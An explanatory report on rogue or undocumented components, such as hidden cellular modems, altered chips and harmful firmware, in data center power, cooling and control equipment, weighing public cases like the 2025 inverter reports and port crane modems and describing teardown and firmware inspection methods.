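# Finding Rogue Components in Data Center Power, Cooling and Control Equipment: Teardowns, Imaging, Radio Surveys and Hardware Bills of Materials

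## What is a rogue component, and which facility equipment could carry one?

A data center's facility equipment is the machinery that supports its servers and network switches. Transformers and batteries supply electricity, pumps and fans carry away heat, and small industrial computers switch this machinery on and off. Nearly every piece now contains circuit boards that the buyer rarely sees. A pump drive or battery inverter, for example, arrives as a closed cabinet, and most owners have only the manual as a guide to what is inside.

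An undocumented component is a part that is in a product but not in its manuals, parts list or contract, whatever the reason. A rogue component is an undocumented or altered part that could give someone access or control the owner did not agree to. The term became common in May 2025, when a Reuters report carried by TechCentral described unlisted communication devices in some Chinese-made solar inverters and batteries. Facilities Dive, a trade publication for building managers, explained that the devices counted as rogue because nobody had disclosed them. The lack of disclosure does not by itself prove intent.

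*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, includes tampering with cables, cooling or power systems before they are installed among the threats to AI data centers. The institute considers hardware made in China especially risky, but adds that products made elsewhere may be susceptible too.

### Following the power and the cooling

Small data centers draw power from the local distribution network. Sites that need more than about 100 megawatts connect to the high-voltage transmission grid, as Mohammadi, Wang and colleagues explain in *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026). Transformers then lower the voltage, typically to 480 volts, for the computers, cooling plant and backup systems. A conventional transformer is mostly iron and copper and works without a processor. Its electronics are in the surrounding temperature and gas monitors,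 fan controls and relays that disconnect it during a fault. Gladstone AI, a security consultancy, has claimed that some Chinese-made transformers contained back-door electronics. The passage quoted in Popular Information's *Musk's AI supercomputer, used by U.S. military, secretly relies on Chinese hardware* identifies no particular transformer, so it is weak evidence.

*Toward Next-Generation AI Data Centers* (2026) describes a move to solid-state transformers, which do the same job as conventional transformers but use fast semiconductor switches, and so need processors, sensors and firmware (the software stored inside a device). It also describes battery units in individual server racks, which replace the central backup system and could save about 10% of the energy used in power delivery. Both changes probably save space or electricity but add more programmable boards.

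Beyond the transformer, most of the machines on the path convert electricity from one form to another. An inverter turns direct current, the kind a battery supplies, into alternating current. It contains large power transistors, a control board that measures current and voltage and times the switching, and usually some means of communication. The battery beside it has its own boards that monitor the cells. According to the International Energy Agency, as quoted in Supply Chain Connect's *Small Components With Outsized Supply Chain Risks*, modern inverters are usually connected to the internet or another network, so someone can control them remotely.

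An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) combines several of these parts. One converter turns incoming alternating current into direct current, a battery stores energy, and an inverter turns direct current back into alternating current for the computers. IEEE's *Data Center Power* describes how the UPS carries the load when the grid fails until the generators start, and how automatic transfer switches move the site from one source to the other. Older units interact with the grid mainly to charge and synchronize. Newer "grid-interactive" models add digital controllers and communication interfaces to respond to a grid operator. Mohammadi and colleagues describe a mode in which an external command takes such a unit off the grid entirely and leaves the batteries to supply the whole load. Customers pay for this kind of remote control, so the security concern is whether anyone else could send the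 command.

Data center equipment can disturb the grid even without an attack. After a fault on a transmission line in Virginia, several data centers switched to backup power and about 1,500 megawatts of demand disappeared from the grid at once, which forced operators to intervene. The equipment was following its own protection settings, which are stored in the kind of electronics this report examines. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that converters, protection logic and cooling equipment all affect how a data center behaves toward the grid.

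Diesel generators contain more digital equipment than their appearance suggests. Midwest Engines & Generators' *Submittal Package* (2026), a dealer's specification for a 300-kilowatt Caterpillar unit, lists an engine controller, a control panel, a remote alarm panel and a telematics unit, which reports the machine's condition to a distant server. Generators at large data centers are usually several times bigger and have at least as much electronics. Caterpillar said in *Cat Connect Remote Asset Monitoring Solution Now Standard on Diesel Generator Sets* (2022) that more than 18,000 of its units had left the factory with the connection hardware installed. Depending on the model, the system tracks between 13 and 200 measurements and sends them over a cellular or local network, so it is quite normal for an inspector to find a modem in a generator.

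In the cooling system, chillers produce cold water, pumps push it to the server halls and fans blow the heat away outdoors. A variable-frequency drive sets the speed of each large motor by converting alternating current to direct current and back at a chosen frequency, so every drive contains an inverter, along with a control board and often a slot for a communication card. The controllers, one level above the drives, are small industrial computers that use temperature and pressure readings to control which equipment runs. In the product line that Trane (2025) describes, a controller on each machine feeds a controller for the whole chiller plant, and the line also includes a building management system and a remote service link. Johnson Controls sells chillers with factory-installed connectivity and more than 200 data points, according to Buildings' *Johnson Controls Launches Connected Smart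 Ready YORK Chillers* (2026).

Practically all of this equipment could carry a rogue component, since it all has boards, a power supply and a plausible reason to communicate. The equipment differs in how much it controls, so a compromised sensor on one fan is a nuisance, but a compromised UPS controller can cut power to a hall of servers. US policy has concentrated on electrical equipment. An executive order of August 2026, the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System*, restricts some foreign-produced grid equipment. According to projectfinance.law's *Trump Bans More Power Equipment*, the order could cover substation transformers, grid-connected inverters, battery storage and UPS systems that support critical infrastructure. The law firm McGuireWoods (2026) notes that several of these are particularly important to data center projects.

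### Four cases

Discussions of "rogue devices" tend to run together four situations that call for different kinds of search.

A rogue component can be *an extra radio or modem* that someone has added and that is not part of the product's design. Such modules are cheap and small, but capable. Telit Cinterion, which makes cellular modules, calls them "essentially communication computers" that come with their maker's own code. The company competes with Chinese module makers and has an interest in alarming their customers, but its technical description is fair.

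The component may also be *an ordinary communication part that the documents leave out*. The manufacturer designed it in, for servicing or for another version of the product, but the manual doesn't mention it. It can look identical to the previous case, with the same module in the same position. To tell the two apart, an inspector needs design files, purchasing records or the manufacturer's explanation to show how the part got there. A US Department of Energy spokesman made a similar point to Reuters in 2025, saying that undisclosed functions "may not have malicious intent" but that buyers still need to understand what they have received.

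Regulators can avoid the question of intent by defining the risk as a capability. In its August 20 notice, the FCC (2026), the US communications regulator, applied its restrictions to any foreign-produced, grid-interactive inverter that "contains, or is designed, equipped, or configured to accept" a part for remote communication, subject to some exemptions. An empty slot for such a part is enough to meet this definition. The definition excludes inverters that do not run in parallel with the utility grid, because the Department of War considers their risks local and manageable. A data center owner may see this differently, because a UPS that never sends power to the grid can still cut power to the equipment it supplies, and that local effect is the main problem for the owner.

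A rogue component can be an altered or counterfeit chip. An altered chip is an integrated circuit whose design or contents differ from what its maker specified. Most counterfeits are fraud, in which a seller relabels a used chip as new or passes off a copy as the original, and the chip is likely to fail early. A hardware Trojan is a deliberate change to the circuit that makes the chip misbehave under certain conditions. Counting parts and comparing them with a list will not expose either one, because the chip sits where the drawings show a chip and has the expected part number printed on top.

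In the case of *correct hardware running harmful firmware*, every part is genuine and documented, but the code is dangerous. CISA's *EG4 Electronics EG4 Inverters (Update A)*, an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency, warns of an inverter whose firmware updates lack an integrity check, which would reveal tampering. Someone who could alter an update could change what the inverter does without touching its components. Inspecting the parts cannot show whether the firmware is harmful, so the inspector has to read out the stored code and compare it with a trusted copy, or watch how the device behaves.

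The boundaries are not always clear. The SIM7600G, an ordinary cellular modem from SIMCom, accepts an undocumented command that gives an attacker full control of the modem, according to *CVE-2025-26412 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, NVD. The attacker first needs physical access, or remote access to the device that communicates with the modem. A teardown would find a common modem and a parts list would confirm it, because only the command is undocumented. Just Security's *Securing Solar* draws a similar distinction between insecure software and vulnerable hardware, which is useful, though a communication module falls into both categories.

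### Why a cellular modem matters

A firewall is a device at the edge of a network that passes or blocks traffic according to rules the owner sets. An air gap is stricter, because the owner leaves the control network without any outside connection. Both protect only the routes the owner knows about.

A cellular modem exchanges data with a distant server over a mobile operator's network. It has a SIM card, or an electronic equivalent on the board, and registers with a nearby mast as a phone does. Its traffic doesn't pass through the site's cables, so the site's firewall can't block or record it. A cabinet containing such a modem gives an otherwise air-gapped network a connection to the outside.

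The harm a modem could do depends on what it connects to inside the machine. If it only receives copies of temperature readings, it can leak data and do little else. A link to the control processor is far more serious, because it may let someone outside the site change settings, stop the unit or load new firmware. If that processor is also on the building's control network, the intruder may be able to reach other machines. When the FCC (2026) first restricted foreign-produced inverters in July, it cited a government finding that remote connectivity could let foreign firms turn inverters off or use them to collect data. The August definition treats wired Ethernet as the same risk. At a site with a well-kept firewall, Ethernet is slightly less risky than a modem, because its traffic to the outside has to pass a point where the owner can see it.

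A modem works only if it has power, a working subscription and a signal, and reception is poor inside a steel cabinet in a concrete basement. Wi-Fi and Bluetooth reach only short distances, so they need a receiver nearby or a local network to join.

Documented modems bypass the firewall in the same way, and manufacturers advertise the fact. Climate Control News reported that Trane introduced a cellular modem with the argument that connecting equipment to a building's IT network raises problems of complexity, cost and security. Trane (2026) includes a cellular modem among its connected products for data center cooling. Documented modems differ from undocumented ones only in that the owner knows about them and can decline the option, remove the SIM or ask who has access to the server at the other end.

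### Innocent explanations

Remote servicing probably explains many unexpected modems. The manufacturer wants to predict failures and honor warranties, and it fits the same hardware to every unit. A data center operator may buy that unit as part of a larger package from an integrator, a company that assembles equipment from several makers, and may never receive the documentation that mentions the modem.

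Shared boards are another common cause. Designing a circuit board is expensive, so manufacturers use one bare board for several products. Altium's *Design Variants*, a guide to circuit-design software, lists the options for each position on the board: fit the part, leave it off, change its value or use a different part. NI's *Variants* gives the example of one board for North America and Europe, with room for the components of both versions. A basic model may have empty pads for a radio that only the expensive model uses. It may also have the radio itself, if a single build for all customers costs the factory less. In 2025 the Danish trade association Green Power Denmark reported unexplained components on circuit boards for energy equipment. According to pv magazine, the boards suited a range of applications, and the association did not know whether there was malicious intent.

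Substituted parts can also add undocumented functions. Average lead times for power cables and large transformers roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024, according to International Energy Agency figures that Song and colleagues cite. When electronic parts also run short, manufacturers use what they can get, and the replacement may do more than the original. Many inexpensive processors include a Wi-Fi or Bluetooth radio on the same chip. An engineer who chooses one for its price adds a radio to the product, perhaps without ever switching it on, and the manual may not mention it.

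None of this makes the part safe, because an intruder could use a forgotten service modem with an old password about as effectively as a planted one.

### Every unit or one unit

A factory-wide alteration changes every unit of a model or batch. A targeted alteration changes one or a few units meant for a particular buyer, and someone could make it at the factory, in a warehouse, during shipping or during a repair. The two types evade different kinds of search.

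Suppose a site has 200 drives of the same model. If all of them contain an extra modem, an inspector can find it by opening any one, provided they recognize it. Comparing that drive with a reference unit, a drive believed to be sound, will not help if the reference unit came from the same production line and contains the same modem. If only one of the 200 has the modem, comparison works very well, but the inspector has to open the right drive, and a single random pick has a 1 in 200 chance of being that drive. A manufacturer could also ship the same ordinary modem to every customer, and a harmful firmware update could later go to only one of them. Comparing parts would not reveal this attack, because the targeted customer's hardware would match everyone else's.

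The inspector also has to decide how closely to look. Opening the cabinet reveals antennas, plug-in cards and separate modems. At the board level, the inspector identifies individual components and traces their connections. The next level is the package, the plastic or ceramic case around a chip, whose markings and internal wiring can reveal a counterfeit. The last is the silicon, the circuit itself, where a hardware Trojan would be. Examining it generally destroys the chip. An extra modem is usually visible at the cabinet or board level, but a radio on the same chip as a processor is not a separate part, so the inspector has to know what that chip can do.

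## What has been found in real equipment?

Public evidence of rogue components in power and control equipment is thin. Several alarming reports have appeared since 2018, but most relied on unnamed officials, and hardly any included a product name, a photograph or a test result.

### The Reuters report of May 2025

The best-known case comes from a Reuters report of May 14, 2025, carried by TechCentral. Two people told Reuters that US experts who take apart grid equipment to check its security had found communication devices in some Chinese solar inverters whose product documents did not list them. One of the two added that undocumented devices, including cellular radios, had also been found in batteries from several Chinese suppliers over the previous nine months. The report does not mention cellular radios in the inverters.

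Neither person would name a manufacturer or say how many devices the experts had found. Reuters also could not determine how many inverters and batteries the experts had examined, so it is unclear how common such devices are.

The report named no product, so no manufacturer could respond about a specific one. Huawei, the world's largest inverter supplier, which left the US inverter market in 2019, declined to comment. The Chinese embassy in Washington objected to "distorting and smearing" China's achievements in infrastructure. The US Department of Energy neither confirmed nor denied the finding. Its spokesman said that getting manufacturers to disclose what their products can do was a significant challenge, and that the department was working on contract terms and on software bills of materials, which are inventories of the code in a product. An accurate inventory of code could still omit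 an added modem. In a longer version of the report, reprinted by the US military magazine The Watch, the spokesman also said that more domestic manufacturing would help put trusted equipment on the grid.

Reuters quoted Mike Rogers, a former director of the National Security Agency, as saying that China has an interest in being able to disrupt foreign infrastructure. His argument about motive is reasonable, but he did not claim to have seen the devices.

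Security specialists were unimpressed. Schneier (2025), in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, called the article "short on fact and long on innuendo" and asked for more detail and named sources. Uri Sadot's doubts are more telling because he has a commercial interest in people worrying about inverters. He appeared in the original report as a cybersecurity director at SolarEdge, an Israeli inverter manufacturer, and warned that someone who controlled enough home inverters could do great damage to the grid. By September 2025 he was running a solar security firm, but he still thought the burden of proof had not been met. He told pv magazine that nobody had produced a "smoking gun", meaning a public, well-documented teardown of an inverter with an illicit communication device. No such teardown seems to have appeared in 2026 either.

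A working cellular modem should also leave evidence outside the cabinet, because the mobile operator keeps records of the device and its subscription. Investigators with legal powers could probably find out whether a particular modem had ever connected and who was paying for it, but no such records have become public.

### The Energy Department's inspection

The closest thing to an official answer is an unpublished Energy Department analysis dated January 20, 2026. The department gave it to energy companies, and the public knows about it through pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices* (2026) and an article by Groom of Reuters. The department's national laboratories inspected about 30 inverters. In two of them, the observed communications did not match the official documentation. The department judged both differences "non-malicious" and "non-intentional",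 and said it had "no definitive evidence" that anyone had deliberately added malicious wireless functions to the inverters it examined.

The department also explained that an inverter's "as built" documents often list only the communication features that are switched on, according to pv magazine, so a radio that is present but inactive may not appear in them. This fits the shared circuit boards described in the previous section. The department advised owners to check which communication protocols their inverters support and to disable those they don't need. Where there are concerns about foreign control involving a manufacturer or installer, it also suggested analyzing the firmware in detail and using US companies for maintenance.

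The analysis supports the milder claim in the Reuters report, that some inverters have undocumented communications. These occurred in two of about 30, which is not a trivial share. The analysis does not support the idea that someone planted them.

However, neither news report identifies the models, describes the two mismatches or explains how the laboratories ruled out intent. The 30 inverters may not include the ones Reuters' sources meant, and such a small sample could easily miss a targeted alteration. Both reports cover only inverters, so the claim about cellular radios in batteries remains neither confirmed nor refuted.

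The department's phrase "no definitive evidence" leaves room for suggestive or ambiguous evidence. Groom begins by saying that officials found "no evidence" of malicious equipment, which is a slightly stronger claim than the department made.

### A shutdown without a hidden radio

In November 2024, some solar inverters in the United States stopped working and displayed instructions for owners to contact their dealer. The inverters came from Deye, a Chinese manufacturer that also supplies hardware and software to the American brand Sol-Ark. People often mention this incident with the Reuters report, but it had a different cause.

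According to *Photovoltaics*, published by the German technology site heise online, Deye told the site that its contracts forbid distributors to sell models in the United States that lack UL certification, an American product-safety approval. It said its inverters regularly check whether they are authorized and automatically display the message if the check fails. Deye said that only "a few inverters" had shown the message and denied controlling any of them remotely. Sol-Ark told the site that the affected units were Deye-branded inverters sold without authorization in the United States and Puerto Rico, and that Sol-Ark had no control over what Deye did.

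The dispute also seems to have been at least partly about who had the right to sell in the American market. EG4 Electronics (2024), a competitor, noted in a joint statement with its partner Luxpowertek that the messages on the inverters referred to exclusivity agreements. EG4 had an interest in embarrassing a rival, but anyone with a stopped inverter could read the message on its screen. BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* reports that Sol-Ark offered the affected owners equivalent inverters at a reduced price until the end of the year.

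Whether this counts as a remote shutdown depends on how the check worked. BornCity, a technology blog, reported that only Deye inverters without an internet connection would keep working. If so, the check probably relied on a server or on an instruction that had arrived over the internet. It makes little difference to the owner whether this counts as a remote shutdown, since the manufacturer could still stop equipment it no longer owned.

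Later accounts made the incident sound more like an attack. Bastille, a company that sells radio-detection systems, wrote that "China" had remotely shut down "commercial-scale" inverters in the United States and other countries, citing three people briefed on the incident. But EG4's statement was about homeowners, and the only organization with a known role was a company enforcing its sales terms. Just Security described a manufacturer disabling devices "nationwide", which is hard to reconcile with Deye's "a few", and nobody has published a count.

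A teardown would not have shown that this could happen. In June 2024, five months before the shutdown, members of an electronics forum discussed a video in which a hobbyist took apart a Deye hybrid inverter. The discussion, *Deye Solar Hybrid Inverter EXTREME TEARDOWN*, lists some of the main parts, all of them ordinary: a Texas Instruments processor with a smaller one beside it, Panasonic relays and a GigaDevice chip for the display. The authorization check was in the firmware, which one participant wished somebody would reverse-engineer.

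The shutdown is the best-documented case of solar inverters stopping against their owners' wishes, and it did not involve a rogue component. Sadot told pv magazine that manufacturers do not need hidden devices to control large numbers of inverters, because they already service them over the internet. A European inverter manufacturer said much the same in PV Tech's *'Rogue' devices found in Chinese solar inverters raises cybersecurity alarm in Europe* (2025). A Norwegian test of a Chinese-made electric bus raised a similar concern about access through the manufacturer's connection.

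### Unexplained parts in Denmark

A week after the Reuters report, Green Power Denmark reported unexplained components on imported circuit boards meant for the country's energy supply. In this case, unlike the American one, a named official spoke on the record. Jørgen Christensen, the association's technical director, told Jacobsen and McFarlane of Reuters that the components were found during a routine examination of boards that were about to go into energy equipment.

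The energy companies had asked an outside party to examine the boards before connecting them, according to doi.dk's *Electronics for the Danish energy sector contained mysterious parts* (2025). Danish law did not require this check, but some companies choose to do it for critical parts. After the components were found, the companies' side paused its work with the supplier and informed the authorities.

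Christensen said he was not allowed to describe the components, and he declined to name the country of origin or the equipment the boards were for. It is therefore unknown whether the parts could communicate, so this should not be counted as a second discovery of hidden radios. According to pv magazine, in June the association ruled out any connection with solar inverters and said it was asking suppliers why the parts were there. The outcome of the investigation does not appear to be public.

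The case is good evidence that undocumented parts reach buyers of energy equipment, but it doesn't show sabotage. It was also a modest success for inspection, because the examiner found the parts before anyone had connected the boards, when rejecting them was still fairly easy.

### Roadside equipment, and one report told many times

On August 20, 2025, the US Federal Highway Administration sent a security note about solar-powered roadside equipment, such as traffic cameras, weather stations and vehicle chargers. According to Reuters' *US warns hidden radios may be embedded in solar-powered highway infrastructure* (2025), the agency wrote that undocumented cellular radios had been found in "certain foreign-manufactured power inverters and BMS" (battery management systems, which monitor and protect a battery's cells). The agency advised highway authorities to list their inverters, scan them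 for unexpected transmissions, disable or remove any undocumented radios and divide their networks into segments.

The note probably doesn't independently confirm the May report. The Department of Transportation, the agency's parent, told Reuters that the note "summarises public and unclassified reporting". The most prominent public reporting at the time was Reuters' own article from May, so the note may partly repeat it. The agency also cited federal and state-level reports and national assessments, which could contain independent findings, but none of these is available to check. When Reuters asked for more information, CISA referred it to the Department of Transportation, which referred further questions back to CISA.

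The public account gives no indication that anyone had found a radio in a roadside device. Sadot complained to pv magazine that the note did not make clear which equipment was suspect or "whether anything was found". Lemos, writing for the security publication Dark Reading, thought undocumented cellular radios were unlikely to be malicious. The advice to list and scan equipment was sensible whether or not the original report was right.

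The May report also changed as other people repeated it. Reuters had mentioned cellular radios in batteries, but the highway note put them in inverters as well. Reuters' sources had said that the devices could allow someone to get around firewalls. In its Danish coverage, doi.dk wrote that the transmitters "were programmed to" do so, and described the two people familiar with the matter as government sources. That December, the Office of Rep. Fulcher (2025) wrote in a congressional letter to the Commerce Department that Reuters had "revealed" undisclosed devices in inverters "deployed across the nation". Just Security also presented the discovery as established. None of these accounts added an observation of a device, so they are not separate confirmations of what the same two people told Reuters.

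Some who responded also stood to gain from restrictions on Chinese products. The head of the US Solar Energy Industries Association told PV Tech that the finding was "even more reason" for Congress to keep tax credits that support domestic manufacturing. The European Solar Manufacturing Council, which represents some Europe-based solar companies, called for rigorous audits and had already asked for limits on remote access by high-risk Chinese manufacturers. They may still be right, but their statements are not evidence about what was inside the inverters.

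The US has since moved to restrict foreign-produced inverters without a public example of a rogue device. The FCC's *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) justifies the restrictions by quoting passages about remote connectivity and dependence on foreign supply, none of which cite a discovered device.

### Modems on port cranes

The strongest public case of undocumented modems in industrial equipment comes from American ports. ZPMC, a Chinese state-owned company, built roughly 80% of the ship-to-shore cranes there. The cranes are relevant to data centers because they use the same kinds of parts as a cooling plant, including motor drives and programmable controllers. Western manufacturers supply some of these parts to ZPMC for installation in China.

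In March 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that an inquiry by two US House committees had found more than a dozen cellular modems on crane components at one port and another modem in a server room at a second port. Some of the modems had active connections to parts that operate the cranes. One port told the committees that it had known about the modems but could not explain why they had been installed.

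The committees' report, published that September, concluded that the ports had not asked for the modems and that the contracts did not include them. The modems' apparent purpose was to collect data on how the equipment was used, a normal reason for a manufacturer to fit one. The committees still considered them a serious weakness because they offered a route around the ports' firewalls.

ZPMC replied in March 2024 that its cranes posed no cybersecurity risk to any port and that the press reports could mislead the public. The American Association of Port Authorities, which represents the ports, said there had been no known security breach involving the cranes. Neither organization denied in its statement that the modems were there.

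This evidence is much better than the evidence about inverters. The manufacturer is named, at least one port acknowledged the modems, and the committees could compare the modems with contracts. But the committees did not publish a technical examination that would let outsiders judge what each modem could do. A connection to an operating component might carry only measurements from the crane, or it might also carry commands to the crane. The committees also did not show that anyone had used a modem to interfere with a crane or spy on a port.

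Perhaps the most useful detail for a data center operator is that one port knew about its modems. Staff can see an unexplained box for years and assume someone else ordered it.

### A diverted transformer and a disputed chip

Two older cases come up constantly in discussions of tampered hardware, although neither has produced a part that outsiders could examine.

In 2019 the Western Area Power Administration, a federal agency that sells hydroelectric power, was expecting a large transformer from the Chinese manufacturer JiangSu HuaPeng for a substation in Colorado. When the transformer arrived at the port of Houston, federal officials sent it to Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico instead. The Wall Street Journal reported the diversion in May 2020, a few weeks after President Trump signed an order restricting foreign grid equipment. The government has never said publicly whether Sandia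 found anything.

Joe Weiss, a control-system security consultant, claimed at the time that a Chinese transformer had contained a hardware back door. Other specialists doubted this, and Weiss did not publish physical evidence. Officials were suspicious enough to go to the considerable trouble of diverting a very heavy piece of equipment, but no findings have been published for the manufacturer to answer. The findings may be secret, or the transformer may have been clean and nobody saw a reason to announce it.

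The other case is the most famous allegation of a planted chip, though it concerns servers rather than facility equipment. In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese operatives had added a chip about the size of a grain of rice to motherboards made for Supermicro, an American server company. The magazine said the attack had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon, and that 17 unnamed people had confirmed parts of the account.

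Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the Bloomberg article's claims in unusually specific terms. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt Apple's and Amazon's denials. Supermicro hired an outside investigations firm, which tested a sample of its motherboards, including the type shown in the article, and found no malicious hardware. This is some evidence against the claims, though Supermicro paid for the work and did not publish it in full. Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security expert whom Bloomberg had quoted by name, later said he was uneasy about the article because the attack it described closely resembled hypothetical examples he had given the reporter.

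Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer version in 2021, again relying mostly on unnamed sources, which Supermicro also rejected. About eight years after the first article, no one has publicly produced an altered board. An attack on this scale should have left many of them with companies that had the skill and motive to examine them, so the absence is fairly strong evidence against the story as Bloomberg told it. It is weaker evidence against a smaller operation aimed at one or two buyers. Published teardowns of counterfeit network switches show that researchers can physically prove hardware was altered when they have it to examine.

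The table sets out how far the public evidence goes in each case.

| Case | A part was present | It was undocumented | Remote use was possible | Intent was shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese inverters in the US, Reuters (2025) | Claimed by two unnamed people | Claimed by the same people | Claimed; no published test | No |
| Chinese batteries in the US, Reuters (2025) | Claimed by one unnamed person | Claimed by the same person | Plausible for cellular radios; no published test | No |
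| Energy Department inspection (2026) | Communications differed from the documents in two of about 30 inverters | Yes, in those two | Details not public | No; judged unintentional |
| Deye shutdown (2024) | No extra part reported | Owners apparently did not expect the authorization check | Units stopped; Deye denies remote control | Deye says it was enforcing sales terms; no sign of sabotage |
| Danish circuit boards (2025) | Yes, according to a named official | Yes | Not disclosed | No |
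| US roadside equipment (2025) | No find in a roadside device made public | Not established | Not established | No |
| Port cranes (2024) | Yes; one port acknowledged the modems | Yes, absent from contracts | Probably; some modems had active connections | No |
| Transformer sent to Sandia (2019) | No public finding | No public finding | No public finding | No |
| Supermicro servers (2018) | Claimed by unnamed people; denied by the companies | Claimed | Claimed | Claimed, without public proof |

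## How is a physical teardown done, and what does it reveal?

Several of these disputes would be easier to settle if someone had published a teardown. In a teardown, inspectors open a unit and identify its boards, parts and connections, often damaging or destroying the unit in the process. This is the most direct way to find an undocumented component and see what it connects to.

Idaho National Laboratory's *Cybersecurity Research and Assessment* (2023) describes how a US government laboratory examines industrial equipment. Researchers set the equipment up as it would run in the field, take it apart down to the circuit boards, copy out the firmware, trace the circuits and look for weaknesses in the code. In parallel, they test it as a "black box", without physical access, to see what an outsider could learn or compromise. The short description omits some steps a data center owner would need,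 such as electrical safety precautions and custody records.

### Choosing the unit and making it safe

A unit that the manufacturer sends for inspection is fine for studying a design but poor for finding a targeted alteration, because the manufacturer knows who will open it. An owner does better to take a unit from a normal delivery without telling the supplier which one. A spare is ideal because it can be examined without stopping a cooling pump. The inspector also needs a reference unit of the same model, hardware revision and firmware version, or many of the differences will have innocent explanations.

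Custody records start when the unit leaves the delivery truck. They list its serial number, the condition of its seals, and the name of everyone who has held it and when. They matter because if a strange part turns up, the manufacturer will reasonably ask whether someone added it after delivery.

The inspector then runs the unit and records its settings, firmware version and network activity. *CyTRICS* (Kleinheider, 2022), a talk by a researcher at the Idaho laboratory, calls this step "check-in". It provides a baseline for later tests and has to come early because the unit may never run again.

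Electrical safety is a bigger problem with facility equipment than with servers. A motor drive on a 480-volt supply holds about 680 volts on its capacitors. A large drive might have 5 millifarads of capacitance, which stores nearly 1,200 joules at that voltage, roughly three times the energy of the strongest shock from a hospital defibrillator. The charge remains after someone switches off the supply. Resistors normally drain it within minutes, but they can fail, so a technician locks the supply off, waits for the time given in the manual and measures the voltage before touching anything.

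Batteries are a greater hazard because they stay charged when the equipment is switched off. A UPS battery string can hold several hundred volts, so technicians split it into lower-voltage sections before working on it. A UPS may also have a second supply through its bypass circuit, which they must isolate too. Electronics specialists who can recognize a modem on a circuit board are not usually qualified to do this work, so a teardown generally needs an electrician as well.

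### From the cabinet to the chips

The inspector photographs the inside before moving anything and again after removing each board. The inspector also photographs both sides of every board, and every cable before unplugging it. These photographs will be the main evidence of the original arrangement, which the teardown destroys.

An industrial drive may contain more than a thousand parts, but most are resistors, capacitors and other simple components. Kleinheider's colleagues concentrate on the parts that store data, process it or communicate. They can identify most of these from the maker's logo and part number printed on top, and look up the data sheet. The data sheet is worth reading even for a familiar-looking chip, because the chip may include a radio that isn't listed in the equipment's manual. If a chip's date code shows that it was made after the unit left the factory, it must have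 been added during a repair or some other intervention.

Radio modules often have a more useful marking. A module approved for sale in the United States normally has an FCC ID, a code whose first characters identify the company that holds the approval. Anyone can enter the code in a public database and find the module's frequencies, its test reports and often photographs of its interior. A product containing such a module should generally show the module's FCC ID on an outside label, so a missing label is itself a discrepancy, though the cause may only be sloppy paperwork. The European CE mark has no equivalent number to look up.

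The inspector also looks for an antenna and a SIM. The antenna can be a rod, a flexible strip glued to a panel, a small ceramic block or a pattern in the board's copper. A thin cable running from a board to a plastic cover or an outside connector may lead to an antenna. A removable SIM card is easy to recognize, and its printed serial number identifies the operator that issued it. An embedded SIM is a chip of about 5 by 6 millimeters soldered to the board, and it looks much like the chips around it. In some newer modems the SIM function is built into the modem chip, so there is no separate part to find.

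The inspector traces a part's connections with a meter and draws a circuit diagram to learn what the part can reach. Idaho National Laboratory pays particular attention to links between boards, and its researchers often listen to the signals on a link to work out which protocol it uses. Many boards have copper tracks in their inner layers, and tracing these may require X-rays.

### Reading the firmware and comparing

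The laboratory's researchers copy firmware by connecting to programming pins on the board, removing the memory chips and reading them separately, or recording a firmware update as it arrives. Any of these methods can fail if the manufacturer has locked the chip or encrypted its contents. The researchers search the code for things such as back doors, open network ports and "undisclosed wireless interfaces". Code that operates a modem, or the address of a distant server, would be strong evidence that a communication part has a purpose.

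The inspector can check a copy against the manufacturer's official file by comparing their hashes, which are short numbers calculated from each whole file. Two files with the same hash are, for practical purposes, identical. This works only if the manufacturer will supply an official file of exactly the same version.

Documents about the hardware can be harder to get. The Department of Energy's *Energy Cyber Sense (ECS)*, a presentation on its supply-chain work, describes how the utility Southern Company tried to collect bills of materials, or lists of contents, for 38 devices in one substation. Of the 17 suppliers, 60% could not provide them. Getting the lists took 60 days and dozens of meetings, and testing showed that several were out of date. If an inspector finds a part that isn't on such a list, the cause may be an error in the list rather than a rogue component.

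Comparing against a reference unit avoids the paperwork, but differences can be hard to interpret because manufacturers change suppliers and revise boards without telling customers. Such changes probably account for most differences between two units, but each difference is still worth explaining, starting with parts that can store code or communicate.

### A pump drive with an unlisted modem

Suppose an inspector opens a drive for a chilled-water pump and finds a cellular module the size of a postage stamp, though the manual lists only a wired network connection. The module could be an inactive option meant for another market, or it could be sending data.

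How the module is attached gives an early clue to its origin. A printed outline on the board, a printed part label and neat machine soldering suggest that the manufacturer included it in the design. Loose wires, hand soldering or leftover soldering residue suggest that it was added later, although factories also make repairs by hand. These signs don't show whether the module works.

The inspector next checks *whether the module has power*. Factories often disable an option by leaving out a voltage regulator or a small linking part, and a module with no electrical path to a supply cannot transmit. If there is a path, the inspector measures the voltage at the module with the unit running. This has to continue for more than a few minutes, because a modem may wake only once a day, or only after a fault or the loss of the wired network. The inspector also has to find out what controls the supply,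 because a module that firmware can switch on is dormant and a future update could activate it.

*A subscription* is harder to rule out. An empty SIM tray and no embedded SIM suggest that the modem has no subscription, but someone with access to the cabinet could insert a card later. If there is a SIM, engineers can put the drive in a shielded room with a small test network and see whether the modem tries to register, and with which subscriber number. Confirming that the account is active requires the mobile operator's records, which an equipment owner normally cannot see. An embedded SIM may also be able to download a new plan, so an inactive account is only weak evidence that the modem will stay without service.

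The most important test is whether the modem can reach the control processor, which sets the motor's speed. The modem probably shares a communications processor with the wired network, and that processor has to exchange data with the control processor. The wiring usually allows traffic both ways, so the firmware determines which commands get through. An analyst can look for code that lets a message from the modem change a setting, then try a harmless change over the test network. The worst result is that the modem can be used to install new firmware, which could remove any limits the old firmware imposed.

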